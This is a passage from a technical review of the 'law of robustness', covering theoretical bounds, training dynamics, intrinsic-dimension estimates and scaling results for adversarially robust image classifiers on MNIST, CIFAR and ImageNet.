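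Li and colleagues choose the signs arbitrarily, so no rule connects the grid position to the label and the classifier has to store the pattern. A bound on the VC dimension then gives a minimum network size of order (2s)^(−(d−1)/6), about 10⁹¹ parameters here. A smaller network has a robust error above a fixed constant. Shrinking the perturbations doesn't help, because one can shrink the difference in the last coordinate even further.

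The same work thus contains an upper bound of about nd for robust training accuracy and an exponential lower bound for robust accuracy on new inputs. The gap between them depends on several assumptions:

- The data is a worst case. Li and colleagues prove that hard patterns exist, not that photographs resemble them.
- The distribution must give every region at least a fixed share of its probability under a uniform distribution. The guaranteed error is proportional to that share, so it nearly vanishes if the data occupies only a few of the grid points.
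- The model's VC dimension must grow at most polynomially with its number of parameters. ReLU networks satisfy this condition.

In this example, too little data would be as serious an obstacle as too few parameters. No training set could reveal an arbitrary pattern on 10⁵⁴⁷ points, so a model of any size would have to guess at the points it had not seen. If the data is viewed as a mixture, it also has far more components than training examples, and the law does not cover that case.

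Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. For data on a surface of low dimension, Li and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters that are exponential in the effective dimension instead of d. They cite a finding that about ten numbers can represent an MNIST digit. With an effective dimension of ten, their lower bound is below one parameter for s = 0.1 and about 5,700 for s = 0.01, ignoring constants, so it does not rule out networks of ordinary size for such data. These results apply only to perturbations that keep the input on the surface, but an ordinary adversarial perturbation can move it off.

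Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy in practice comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than from weak training algorithms. Their theorems show that this is possible, but not that it holds for natural images.

### The gap between robust training and test error

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the training error, the Lipschitz constant and the robust error on new inputs are related. For squared error, More and colleagues study this question. They define the robust error at an example as the largest squared error within distance r of the input.

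Their first lemma needs only a few steps. Moving an input by at most r changes f by at most Lr, so the error at example i stays below |f(x_i) − y_i| + Lr. Now square this and average over the training set. The average of |f(x_i) − y_i| is at most the square root of the training error E, which gives

robust training error ≤ (√E + Lr)²

On new inputs, the robust error is at least the ordinary error, which is at least the noise level σ². The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

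σ² − (√E + Lr)²

If one label in ten is flipped, σ² is 0.36. A model that interpolates the data with L = 1 has a robust training error of at most 0.01 at r = 0.1, so the gap is at least 0.35. If the training error is 0.1 instead of 0, with the same L and r, the gap is at least 0.19. For an interpolating model, the lower bound stays positive as long as Lr is below 0.6.

The guaranteed gap is largest when Lr is zero, where it equals the ordinary overfitting gap. This gap comes from memorized noise, which cannot help on new inputs, and perturbations only weaken the bound. A large gap of this kind is therefore not evidence that a model is brittle.

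More and colleagues then combine the lemma with limits on how well smooth functions can fit chance patterns. For functions whose robust error on new data is small, this gives a lower bound on L that depends on r. With unlimited data, the bound becomes Lr ≥ σ − √(σ² − ε), the point at which the guaranteed gap disappears. For high-dimensional data, the bound doesn't constrain L at any realistic sample size. With d = 784 and ε = 0.36, it would take about 10⁵⁸⁴ examples to do so, even if the bound's unspecified constant were 1. The bound doesn't include the number of parameters, and More and colleagues note that including it requires a further assumption, such as isoperimetry.

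Under isoperimetry, Bubeck and Sellke's generalization bound should also apply to robust error. The highest and lowest values of f within distance r of x are functions of x that are at least as smooth as f and depend on the same p parameters. For models with Lipschitz constant at most L, the gap between robust error on the training points and on new inputs should therefore be at most of order L√(p/(nd)) or 1/√n, whichever is larger, which is the same bound as without perturbations.

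The answer to much of the open question is no. A low training error and a small Lipschitz constant do not imply robust generalization, since the lookup table has both and outputs 0 on almost all new inputs. Robust generalization does not imply a small Lipschitz constant either, because a model can be steep where there is no data. Bubeck and Sellke assumed, for their comparison with experiments, that a small robust error on new inputs should come with a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. That assumption may be reasonable for trained networks, but it is not a theorem.

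A small Lipschitz constant helps make a model robust on new inputs if the model is already accurate on them. Averaging over new inputs instead of training examples in the lemma shows that the robust test error is at most (√T + Lr)², where T is the ordinary test error. This bound holds for any number of parameters, so a small model that is smooth and accurate on new inputs is also robust on them.

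## Whether training finds the smooth solutions that size allows

The law of robustness gives only a necessary condition for smoothness. With about nd parameters, a smooth fit to noisy labels can exist, but the same class of networks also contains steep fits, and which one results depends on training. Setting the output weights of some neurons to zero turns a wide network into a narrow one, so the wide network can express every steep function that the narrow one can.

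Theorists often assume that training finds a smooth function. For example, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains why very large networks do well on new data by assuming that their Lipschitz constant does not depend on their size. It justifies this assumption on the grounds that trained networks usually have fairly small weights.

### Models with an exact solution

Nobody has a general formula for the parameters an ordinary network has after training, but there are formulas for two simplified models. A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Training adjusts only the k output weights, so p = k. A neural tangent model replaces a network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. Very wide networks behave almost like this approximation during training if their starting weights have a suitable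 scale. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Because the output of both models is linear in the parameters, gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to its starting point.

In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) calculate how steep this fit is at a new input drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For inputs of length 1, their measure is the slope there. In random-feature models that fit noisy labels, the slope is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the model has. The law's bound, √(nd/k), drops below 1 once k exceeds nd, so the law alone would allow a much smoother fit.

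Linear models show why extra neurons may not help. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, proves that a linear model that memorizes noisy labels has a slope of at least order √n. Suppose n random inputs of length 1 have coin-flip labels, with n well below d. The inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the smallest weight vector that fits the labels is close to

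y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n

and has a length of about √n. Each label tilts the function slightly, and the tilts extend over the whole space, so they add up everywhere. With 100 examples the slope is about 10, and a change of length 0.1 can take a score from +1 to 0. In a lookup table of bumps, each label affects only the region around its own example.

Most random-feature models contain a linear part of this kind. If the activation has a nonzero average slope, each neuron responds partly in proportion to its weighted sum, and adding neurons reproduces the same linear part more accurately. Bombari and colleagues calculate the slope at a new input by multiplying an "interaction matrix" by the inverse of the kernel and then by the labels. The interaction matrix records how a small change in the new input alters its similarity to each training input, and the kernel is the table of similarities between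 training inputs. The interaction matrix and the kernel both grow in proportion to k, so k cancels out of the slope.

If the activation's average slope is zero, the interaction matrix is far smaller. Bombari and colleagues tested this on 400 to 1,600 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of neurons grew, the network's slope levelled off with the S-shaped activation tanh but kept falling with t², whose average slope is zero. The contrast was similar on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theorem requires n to be well below d^1.5, which is about 22,000 for d = 784, so it does not cover MNIST's 60,000 examples. The growth it proves is also slow, since n^(1/6) is only 6.3 for a dataset of that size.

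Neural tangent models can do better with even activations, which take the same value at t and −t. Bombari and colleagues prove that the slope of such a model at a typical new input is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm. This matches the law and settles the conjecture by Bubeck and colleagues that some activation achieves √(n/k), but only for slopes at typical inputs, and the model may still be steeper at others. The proof also assumes that the number of neurons is at least of order n and at most of order d, so it covers only datasets with few examples relative to their dimension.

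A random-feature or neural tangent model built from even activations gives the same output at x and −x. It therefore has no linear part, which probably explains its smoothness, but it also cannot learn a rule as simple as the sign of u·x.

Dohmatob obtains lower bounds on the average slope in both kinds of model, measured as the square root of the mean squared slope over the sphere. A lookup table has an average slope near zero, but the usual way of fitting these models produces a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, whose shapes the model fixes in advance. This prevents the model from building narrow bumps. For random-feature models with k and d of similar size, the average slope is at least of order

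(σ² − training error) · √n

and the same bound holds for infinitely wide models of both kinds, with ReLU among other activations, when d is at least of order n. With n = d = 784, √n is 28. That is the slope the law assigns to a model with one parameter per example, yet these models have infinitely many. For neural tangent models with about as many neurons as input dimensions, the bound is only √(n/k), in line with the law.

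### Small weights and steep functions

Ordinary training also changes the first layer, and many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly. A training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias. For two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), the weights keep growing after every label is correct, but their proportions settle. In the limit, they satisfy the standard optimality conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights among all networks that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

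In a linear model, the smallest weights give the largest distance between the data and the decision boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that in a two-layer ReLU network small weights can have the opposite effect. Their simplest example, rescaled here to inputs of length 1, has one training input on each of the d coordinate axes. Half the inputs have the label +1 and half have −1. Two networks with one neuron per example both fit these labels exactly:

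f(x) = y₁ · ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + … + y_d · ReLU(2x_d − 1)

h(x) = y₁ · ReLU(x₁) + … + y_d · ReLU(x_d)

where x₁ to x_d are the coordinates of x.

In f, each neuron is active only near its own example, and no change shorter than 0.5 can flip a training label. In h, every neuron is on the verge of becoming active at every other example. With d = 784, raising the 392 coordinates that belong to the other class by 4/784 each takes the score of any example labelled +1 from 1 to −1, although this change has a length of only 0.10. On the sphere, the slope of f is never above 3.5, while that of h reaches 28. Both networks have about 616,000 parameters, which is close to nd and enough for a smooth fit, but h has the smaller weights.

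The general theorem covers every network that training can converge to, assuming that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and each label is reasonably common. Adding one fixed vector with a length of order 1/√n to the examples of one class, and subtracting it from those of the other, flips the network's prediction on every training example. This holds for networks of any width, even though there is a network with n neurons whose predictions on these examples stay the same under any change up to a constant length. The theorem applies only to training examples and requires fewer examples than dimensions. For random inputs, n can be at most about √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

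In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with much larger training sets, of up to d^1.5 random examples. They also set n equal to d and varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, which hardly changed the size of the perturbation. In dimensions up to 1,000, the widest network has at least 8nd parameters. They trained the networks far longer than usual, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, to bring them close to the theoretical limit.

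### Clusters and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to new inputs. Its data forms K clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. If the training set is larger than K by a logarithmic factor, a two-layer ReLU network of any width learns to classify nearly all new inputs correctly. But a single fixed change, with length of order 1/√K relative to the centres, then flips the network's label for nearly all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster can resist any change up to one eighth of the centres' length.

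The labels in this setting contain no noise, so the law does not require a large network. A small robust network exists, but training does not find a robust network at any width. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example would be robust. The trained network is fragile because its output near any input responds to changes in the directions of all K centres, so an attacker can combine small changes along many of them. *Feature Averaging* (2024), named after this bias, tracks gradient descent on similar data.

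The theorem's conditions are strict at realistic sizes. For d = 784, they allow at most 78 clusters, and only if each cluster is almost a single point.

A different activation may remove the problem without adding parameters. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study similar clusters, with perpendicular centres of length 1, and replace each neuron's output with

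ReLU(w·x)^q / ‖w‖^(q−1)

For q = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger q weakens a neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. Neurons then tend to align with individual clusters during training, whereas ordinary ReLU neurons tend to learn the average direction of a whole class.

With the exponent, an attacker also gains nothing by spreading a change over many clusters. Suppose the attacker spreads a change of length r evenly over m centres of the opposite class, moving r/√m towards each. The total response of ordinary ReLU neurons is m · r/√m = r√m, which grows with m. With q = 2, the total is m · (r/√m)² = r² for any m. For 50 clusters, the classifier that uses class averages starts to fail at a distance of about 1/√50, or 0.14. The classifier with one direction per cluster and q of at least 2 works up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres,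 which is the best possible.

Min and Vidal proved these figures for the two classifiers written out explicitly. Their experiments support the conjecture that training finds the robust one when q is about 3 or slightly more. Two-layer networks with the new activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets.

### Width, depth and starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derive upper bounds on how much a network's output changes when its inputs move in random directions. Their main result is for deep ReLU networks whose weights barely move during training. With D layers of width m, the bound contains a term proportional to

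√m · exp(−m/D³)

which rises until m reaches D³/2 and then fades away. For ten layers, the peak is at a width of 500, ignoring constants. In very wide networks the bound levels off at a value that does not depend on the width. For two-layer networks whose weights do move substantially, they find that width helps during the early stage of training.

The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. LeCun initialization draws the weights of the inner layers with variance 1/m, and each extra layer then multiplies the bound by about 0.71. He initialization uses variance 2/m, which removes this factor, and the bound grows with depth. The advantage of LeCun initialization may largely be a matter of scale, because a ReLU layer with these smaller weights also multiplies the signal by about 0.71. At the start of training, the network's outputs therefore shrink along with its slopes.

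These results are weak evidence about adversarial examples, because a random change typically has only about 1/√d of its length in the steepest direction. The bounds are also upper limits, so a bound can rise without the network becoming less stable.

### Slopes of trained networks

Measurements on image networks give more support to the idea that training finds smoother solutions in larger networks. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR images with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed. They varied the number of filters in the first stage from 1 to 64, with later stages growing in proportion, and measured the root-mean-square slope at the training images. The slope rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit every label, and then fell. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels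 changed, the slope peaked at width 14 for plain convolutional networks and at width 5 for ResNet18, a deeper standard design. Test error peaked at about the same width. Slopes at new images and at random noise followed the same pattern.

If the plain networks have the usual five-layer design with 3-by-3 filters, width 14 gives about 76,000 parameters, or 1.5 per training image. Width 64 gives about 1.6 million parameters, which is only about 1% of nd. The slopes therefore start to fall near p = n, where the law's curve also begins. Between these two widths, the law's lower limit on the Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of about 4.5. The average slope need not fall at that rate, because the law limits the steepest slope, not the average.

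In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) measured the largest slope at any training input, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, this bound also rose until the networks could fit the data and then fell. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a growing share of the labels shuffled. When all the labels were shuffled, which is the case closest to the law's setting, the largest networks again fitted the random labels more smoothly than smaller ones.

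A network can be steeper between the training inputs than at any of them, so the largest slope measured at those inputs is only a lower bound on the network's largest slope. In a two-dimensional example, Khromov and Singh found a largest slope of 136 at the training points and only a slightly higher one, 144, over a million points sampled across the input region. Multiplying the layers' largest amplifications gave an upper bound of 389. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. A comparable check of the whole input space is impossible at that size.

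Networks also become much steeper during training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset whose inputs have 40 numbers. The largest slope grew 63-fold in a network with 256 hidden neurons and 40-fold in one with 65,536. In one run, it rose from 0.37 at the start to 9.9 after 10,000 passes through the data and 19.4 after 50,000. Small starting weights therefore do not keep even very wide networks smooth. Part of the growth may occur because cross-entropy training keeps increasing the network's scores. A steeper network is not necessarily easier to attack, since the safe distance depends on the margin divided by the slope.

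Adding neurons may make the fit less steep while the network is barely large enough to fit the labels, and then stop helping. This would explain why the slope falls with width, yet width made almost no difference in the experiments by Vardi and colleagues. The fall begins at the smallest network that can fit the labels, where the fit is steepest. In the experiments with n = d, two neurons were enough to fit the data, so even a width of 100 was far beyond that point. The class stability measured by von Berg and colleagues also fits this explanation, since it rose with width and then levelled off.

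### Stopping before the noise

The law does not apply to a model whose training stops at the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments that Rice, Wong and Kolter published in 2020 as confirmation that early stopping works in practice. Those experiments concerned robust overfitting, in which long adversarial training keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images while robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines. Early stopping uses the parameters the model had around the peak, which one can find by testing the model on images held back from training.

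In random-feature models, Dohmatob's lower bound on the slope is proportional to the gap between the noise level and the training error, so early stopping could allow a smoother solution. Compared with fitting the data exactly, stopping when the training error is half the noise level halves the required slope, and stopping at the noise level removes the requirement. A run reported by Khromov and Singh is consistent with this, since the slope nearly doubled between 10,000 and 50,000 passes.

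However, training error alone does not show whether a model has memorized noise. If one label in ten is flipped, the noise level is 0.36. Suppose a model outputs 0.4 for every training example labelled +1 and −0.4 for every one labelled −1. Its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36, which equals the noise level, so the theorem does not apply. Yet the sign of its output matches every flipped label. Its correlation with the noise is 0.144, compared with 0.36 for an exact fit, so by the argument in the law's proof it needs about 40% of the slope an exact fit needs. Robust accuracy on held-out images is therefore a better guide to when to stop training.

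Early stopping also helps only with steepness that comes from memorizing noise. Frei and colleagues studied clusters with no wrong labels, and the trained network is still fragile because it responds to all the clusters at once. Their theorem describes the limit of long training, so a network stopped earlier might be more robust, but the law gives no reason to expect that.

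## Turning the law into parameter counts for real datasets

The idea that we lack robust image classifiers only because networks are too small comes from a short calculation in Bubeck and Sellke's paper. They require a slope of about 1, ignore constants and logarithms, and conclude that a robust model needs about nd parameters. For d they use the effective dimension of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which it varies. They call this discussion "highly speculative".

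For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke take an effective dimension between about 15 and 150, which gives 1 million to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs, they estimate 10 billion to 100 billion. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had between 0.1 billion and 1 billion, so they raised the possibility that good robust models did not exist yet because networks were about a hundred times too small.

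When Bubeck (2021) announced the result on Twitter, he gave the ImageNet figure as at least 100 billion parameters, "if you squint hard enough", and called the interpretation of the law "fairly speculative". Beygelzimer and colleagues later described the ImageNet sizes in the award citation as a "testable prediction", without these caveats.

### The capacity experiment on MNIST

The evidence for the MNIST figure comes from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who started with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer, and kept doubling all three numbers. They trained each network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. With 5-by-5 filters, the five sizes come to about 13,500, 52,500, 207,000, 822,000 and 3.3 million parameters. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at the third size and reached about 95%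 at the largest. Bubeck and Sellke point out that their range of 1 million to 10 million is closer to this result than the classical count of about n parameters.

The classical count is a weak baseline for MNIST. The small networks that failed under attack could still learn to classify ordinary digits accurately, even though the smallest has less than a quarter as many parameters as there are training images. This is possible because MNIST's labels are so regular.

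The jump occurs because the small networks, when Mądry and colleagues trained them against a strong attack, learned to give every image the same label, which is right about 10% of the time. This shows that robust classification takes a larger network than ordinary classification for this design and training method. It doesn't show that the extra parameters store noisy labels, which is their role under the law.

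The weights of a robust network with the largest architecture suggest another explanation for part of its robustness. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) at each pixel, so its output stays at zero for a dark pixel even if an attacker brightens it a little. Since most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, this threshold removes much of the attack. When Mądry and colleagues tried building the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple attack fooled it on every test image. The threshold is therefore only part of the defence, and it depends on the dataset and on limiting how much an attacker can change each pixel.

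### What the experiment measured

The law concerns Euclidean distance, training error and noisy labels, and the experiment differs on all three.

Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 8.4, but an attacker with a Euclidean limit of 8.4 could also concentrate the change on a few pixels. Resistance to the first attack doesn't imply resistance to the second. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with a Euclidean limit and found fairly good accuracy even at a length of 4.5. However, their attack follows the slope of the loss, which is zero for a thresholded pixel, so it may have missed harmful changes. The accuracies under the per-pixel limit are also upper bounds. A network of the largest size scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack, while the 89.3% reported earlier came from a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

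Robust test accuracy can also level off while the fit to the training set keeps improving. In one experiment in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), robust accuracy on the training images rose to nearly 100% as the network grew, but robust accuracy on test images stopped rising at a modest network size. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with robust accuracy on test images, although the law is about robust accuracy on training images.

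MNIST has few wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the noise level σ² as the error rate of good ordinary models, which they put at a couple of percent. If 2% of ±1 labels were flipped at random, σ² would be 0.078. By the journal version of the theorem, a smooth fit would then take about σ²nd parameters, which lowers the range from 1–10 million to roughly 80,000–800,000. The jump at 207,000 falls within only the lower range, but this is weak evidence either way because both ranges span a factor of ten.

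### How many dimensions images have

Dividing 10 billion and 100 billion by 14 million images gives an effective dimension of about 700 to 7,000. Bubeck and Sellke assumed, without measuring it, that ImageNet's effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below its number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for images of the usual size. But they also cite an estimate of about 40. With that value, nd is about 600 million. Networks of that size already existed, so their brittleness would need another explanation.

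The estimate comes from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which measures how quickly neighbours accumulate around a data point. On a surface with m dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows like r^m, so the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 3.2 times as far away as the nearest in two dimensions, but only 1.06 times as far in 40. Averaging the logarithms of such ratios and taking the reciprocal gives m. Depending on how many neighbours they used, Pope and colleagues obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

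These numbers are probably too low. Pope and colleagues tested the neighbour method on pictures of one dog breed from an image generator controlled by 128 numbers. When they let 64 of those numbers vary and fixed the rest, the estimates were between 20 and 32, and they were about the same when all 128 varied. The generator may not turn every free number into a separate direction of variation, but Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, found the same failure on artificial images whose dimension was known to be 100, for which the method gave 34 to 40. The true value for ImageNet could therefore be much higher than the estimate of 43.

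Stanczuk and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Near the surface on which the data lies, the model's correction to a slightly noisy image points straight back to the surface. The corrections at many points around one image reveal all the directions that lead off the surface, and subtracting the number of these directions from the number of pixels gives the surface's dimension. On the artificial images, this gave 98 and 100. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, about ten times the neighbour estimates.

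Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the images' resolution and contrast, and on the estimator. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports an average of 97 for MNIST at its normal size, but 30 after shrinking the images to 12 by 12 pixels. The eight estimators compared in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gave values between 8 and 85 for the digit 1 alone. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports 21 to 45 for ImageNet's raw koala photographs and about 70 after equalizing their contrast.

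The parameter count also depends on the choice of n. ImageNet has 14 million images, but researchers usually train robust classifiers on a subset of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes.

| Effective dimension | Basis | nd for 14 million images | nd for 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | highest neighbour estimate | 600 million | 55 million |
| 70 | koalas with equalized contrast | 980 million | 90 million |
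| 700 | low end of the prediction | 10 billion | 900 million |
| 7,000 | high end of the prediction | 100 billion | 9 billion |
| 150,528 | every pixel value | 2.1 trillion | 190 billion |

For the smaller set, even an effective dimension of 700 gives a count within the range of the robust networks that existed in 2021.

CIFAR-10 offers a check on the low estimates of dimension. If its 50,000 images have at most 26 dimensions, nd is at most 1.3 million. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and a version ten times as wide, with about 46 million parameters. Widening the network raised accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy on attacked images rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. If the low estimates are right, the wide network had 35 times as many parameters as the law requires and still failed on more than half of the attacked images. If all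 3,072 pixel values count as dimensions, its parameter count was less than a third of nd. Borji (2022) later found in a replication study, *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, that size does help. He took this as support for the law but concluded that size may not be enough for full robustness.

These estimators don't measure quite what the theorem uses, because they count directions, and isoperimetry depends on how far the data extends along its longest one. For a Gaussian distribution with unequal spread, the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction replaces d in the law. If the most variable direction, such as overall brightness, carried a tenth of the total variance, this ratio would be 10, however many minor directions an estimator found. Treating the data as a mixture can give a larger value if the images within each component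 vary more evenly.

### The reply about small components

Bubeck and Sellke doubt that an estimate like 40 suits their setting, for a different reason. On a sphere with m dimensions and radius r, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by about Lr/√m, the same as on a sphere of radius 1 with m/r² dimensions. Data on a small sphere therefore behaves as if it had more dimensions. A typical image has length 1 in these units, so a component with 40 dimensions would act like one with 700 if its images lay within 24% of that length from its centre, and like one with 7,000 if they lay within 7.6%.

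This may well hold for some groups of similar photographs, and it does strengthen the lower bound on L, but it still doesn't support the prediction that larger networks would be robust. Two images in the same component are at most 2r apart, so fitting labels of +1 and −1 to them takes a slope of at least 1/r, or 13 for r = 0.076, whatever the size of the model. A lookup table with about 40 numbers per image, or 600 million in all, already achieves a slope of this order. Beyond that size, the law's lower bound keeps falling, but the smallest achievable slope does not. If ImageNet consists of such small components, a network that memorizes conflicting labels within them will still be steep with 100 billion parameters.

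### The bound with its constants

All these counts treat the unknown constant in the law as 1. With the explicit constants of the conference version, the bound on L adds nothing for a dataset of MNIST's size, and solving it for p shows how few parameters it guarantees. A model with L = 1 needs

p · log(60WJ/ε) ≥ (ε/512)² · nd

where the logarithm is the one from the grid argument and the isoperimetry constant c is 1. For MNIST with all 784 dimensions and a generous ε of 0.36, the right-hand side is 23. The theorem therefore proves that a smooth fit takes at least 23 parameters, and a logarithm of 28 reduces even that to less than one.

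The bound is almost as weak for ImageNet. With 14 million images and every pixel value counted as a dimension, the lower bound is about 1 million parameters, or one for every 13 images. With an effective dimension of 43, it is about 300 parameters.

A mixture of k components requires more examples, because nε² must be at least 10⁴ · k · log(8k/δ). With one component for each digit and a failure probability δ of 1%, the minimum is 6.9 million images.

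The true minimum number of parameters is probably far above 23, because the theorem's constants are loose. For isoperimetric data of MNIST's size, it lies between 23 and the 47 million numbers in the lookup table. The theorem gives the rate at which the requirement grows with n and d, but not the model size at which robustness should appear on a particular dataset. Testing that rate would require experiments that vary n and d and measure how this size changes. The MNIST experiment has only one value each of n and d, and almost any result between 100,000 and 47 million parameters would have matched some reasonable choice of effective dimension and noise level.

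## Image classifiers: what size, data and compute have bought

The MNIST experiment varied only the size of the network. Later experiments on harder image datasets also varied the number of training images and the amount of computation, with hundreds of training runs, enough to estimate how much each factor contributes. Robust accuracy rises with scale, but most of the gain comes from more data and longer training, and each further percentage point requires a much larger increase in scale than the last.

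### The records in 2026

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, robust accuracy rose from 44% for an early network by Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). In April 2026, the top score on RobustBench was still only 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bunzel lists 75.28% as the highest score, for the same network with an extra filtering step, but a stronger attack reduces that to 73.10%, so the extra step has no proven benefit. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a 2023 model.

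The usual limit for ImageNet is half as large, 4/255. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its best ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 62.12%, and the newest entry dated from 2024. Two published results missing from the leaderboard are much higher. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% with a network of about a billion parameters, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%.

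Robust models still make more mistakes on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues' network correctly classifies 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. Part of that difference comes from network design. Bunzel compared each of 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary model of the same design and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 8.5 points.

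The CIFAR-10 scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the leading models train on synthetic images that may resemble the test images too closely. Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate this possibility in *Rethinking RobustBench*.

### Small returns on computation

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the number of attack steps during training and the length of training, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. They then sorted the runs by total computation, took the best robust accuracy at each level, and fitted the curve

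robust accuracy = 50.86 · C^0.01

where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would take a model from 60% to 61.4%. They note that ordinary accuracy grows much faster with computation under standard training.

The curve is a rough guide because it covers only a hundredfold range of computation, and details of the training recipe matter more than any factor it includes. When Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, they got 59.92% and could not find the reason. By their formula, closing that gap through computation alone would take nearly 400 times as much computation.

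The low exponent also partly reflects a shortage of data. Networks trained with synthetic images improved faster with compute than those trained without them. Their size also mattered more, and the choice of loss function mattered less.

### A formula for size, data and quality

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues used diffusion models to generate up to 100 million more for each experiment. Over 238 training runs, they combined eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, with datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images as a standard network represents them, and is 0 when the two match. Their generators' distances ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

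A training step in these experiments takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. An ordinary step takes the equivalent of three passes through the network, one to compute the output and about two to work out how to change the weights. A step in these experiments takes about 21 passes for a ten-step attack on each image, then six more for the update.

Their main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters p, the number of training images n and the quality score q:

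loss = 6.69 / p^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + q)^(−0.28) / n^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + q)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. Better images reduce the third, but a larger network or dataset does not. The loss combines errors on clean images with a penalty for outputs that change under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert this loss into robust accuracy. On that line, a fall of 0.01 in the loss raises robust accuracy by about 0.75 percentage points.

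For the largest network, with 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms are 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to 0.731, or a robust accuracy of about 71%. The formula then gives the most that each kind of improvement could add:

| Improvement, applied in this order | Gain in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 71% |
| Unlimited network size | 4.6 | 76% |
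| Unlimited images of the same quality | 8.2 | 84% |
| Images as good as real ones | 6.1 | 90% |

The predicted plateau is near 90%. With the best generator of the time, it would be about 84%, however large the network and dataset.

Because the exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are small, approaching the plateau takes huge increases in scale. Halving either of the first two terms takes roughly 20 times as many parameters or images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. At that level, the formula's best combination is a network of about 3 trillion parameters and 45 trillion perfect images, with a predicted robust accuracy of about 89%. Their record network took about 1.4 · 10²¹ operations, about 700 million times fewer.

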